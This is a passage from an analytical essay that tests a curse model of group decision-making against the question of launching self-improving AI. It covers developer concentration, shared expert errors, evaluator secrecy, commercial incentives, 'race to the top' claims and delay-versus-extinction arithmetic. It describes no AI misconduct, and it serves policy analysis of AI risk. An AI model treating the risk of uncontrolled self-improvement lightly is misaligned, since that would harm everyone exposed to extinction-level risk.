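### How well the curse explains the danger

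The value of launching self-improving AI is uncertain, and developers disagree about it, as the curse model assumes. But several of the model's other assumptions fit this case poorly.

Few actors are capable of launching AI that improves itself. Alberto thinks two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier. In the earlier example with partly shared errors, adding a second actor raised the chance of a harmful act only from 16% to 25%. So at present, a large part of the danger comes from mistakes that a single developer could make even without competitors. That share will shrink if more organisations acquire the ability. For now, having so few companies makes an agreement much easier, since they all know one another and could meet at short notice.

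Such an agreement is less reliable if experts make the same mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Both underestimated the speedup. If AI developers also share mistakes, a vote among them adds little to one company's opinion. That possibility is a serious problem for OpenAI's proposal and a reason to include people who do not build AI.

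Sharing more evidence would normally help, but here it could speed up the race. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish said that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. He may be right, but he acknowledged that Anthropic also has a commercial reason for secrecy. A trusted evaluator could partly solve this problem by examining several companies and reporting how dangerous the work looks without explaining how to copy it. The public would then have to rely on the evaluator's judgment, as it already does with METR's report.

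The model also assumes that actors care only about the common good, whereas AI companies have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News. Suppose going ahead gains a company 1 but does the world a net harm of 1 (V* = −1), and the company weighs the two equally. It will go ahead half the time, just as if it had overestimated the act's value by 1. With five such companies and independent errors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 97%. Better evidence would correct an honest mistake but not remove the private gain. Governments would have to do that by changing the companies' incentives, for example through liability or penalties.

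The harm also depends on who acts. Amodei also expects other companies to copy a careful developer's methods. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that the leading company has the most influence but also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic is much safer than its rivals, its restraint could do harm, which cannot happen in the basic model. But any company has an interest in believing that it is safer. The claim also does not answer the objection about consent, since the people at risk have not chosen Anthropic to protect them.

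That leaves the cost of waiting, which supporters of AI often put very high. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. One can test this argument by assuming, very generously, that a successful launch would immediately prevent every death in the world. About 7 million people die in six weeks, or 0.09% of everyone alive. A six-week delay would therefore save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points. For a year's delay, the figure is about 0.8 percentage points. (Bostrom's simplest model assumes a higher death rate, which would raise it to about 2.5.)

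If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the risk starts above a few per cent, a delay of that length is easily worth it even for people alive today. This calculation leaves out the danger that a less careful rival would use the time to get ahead, so that danger, rather than the delay in benefits, is the strongest argument against waiting.
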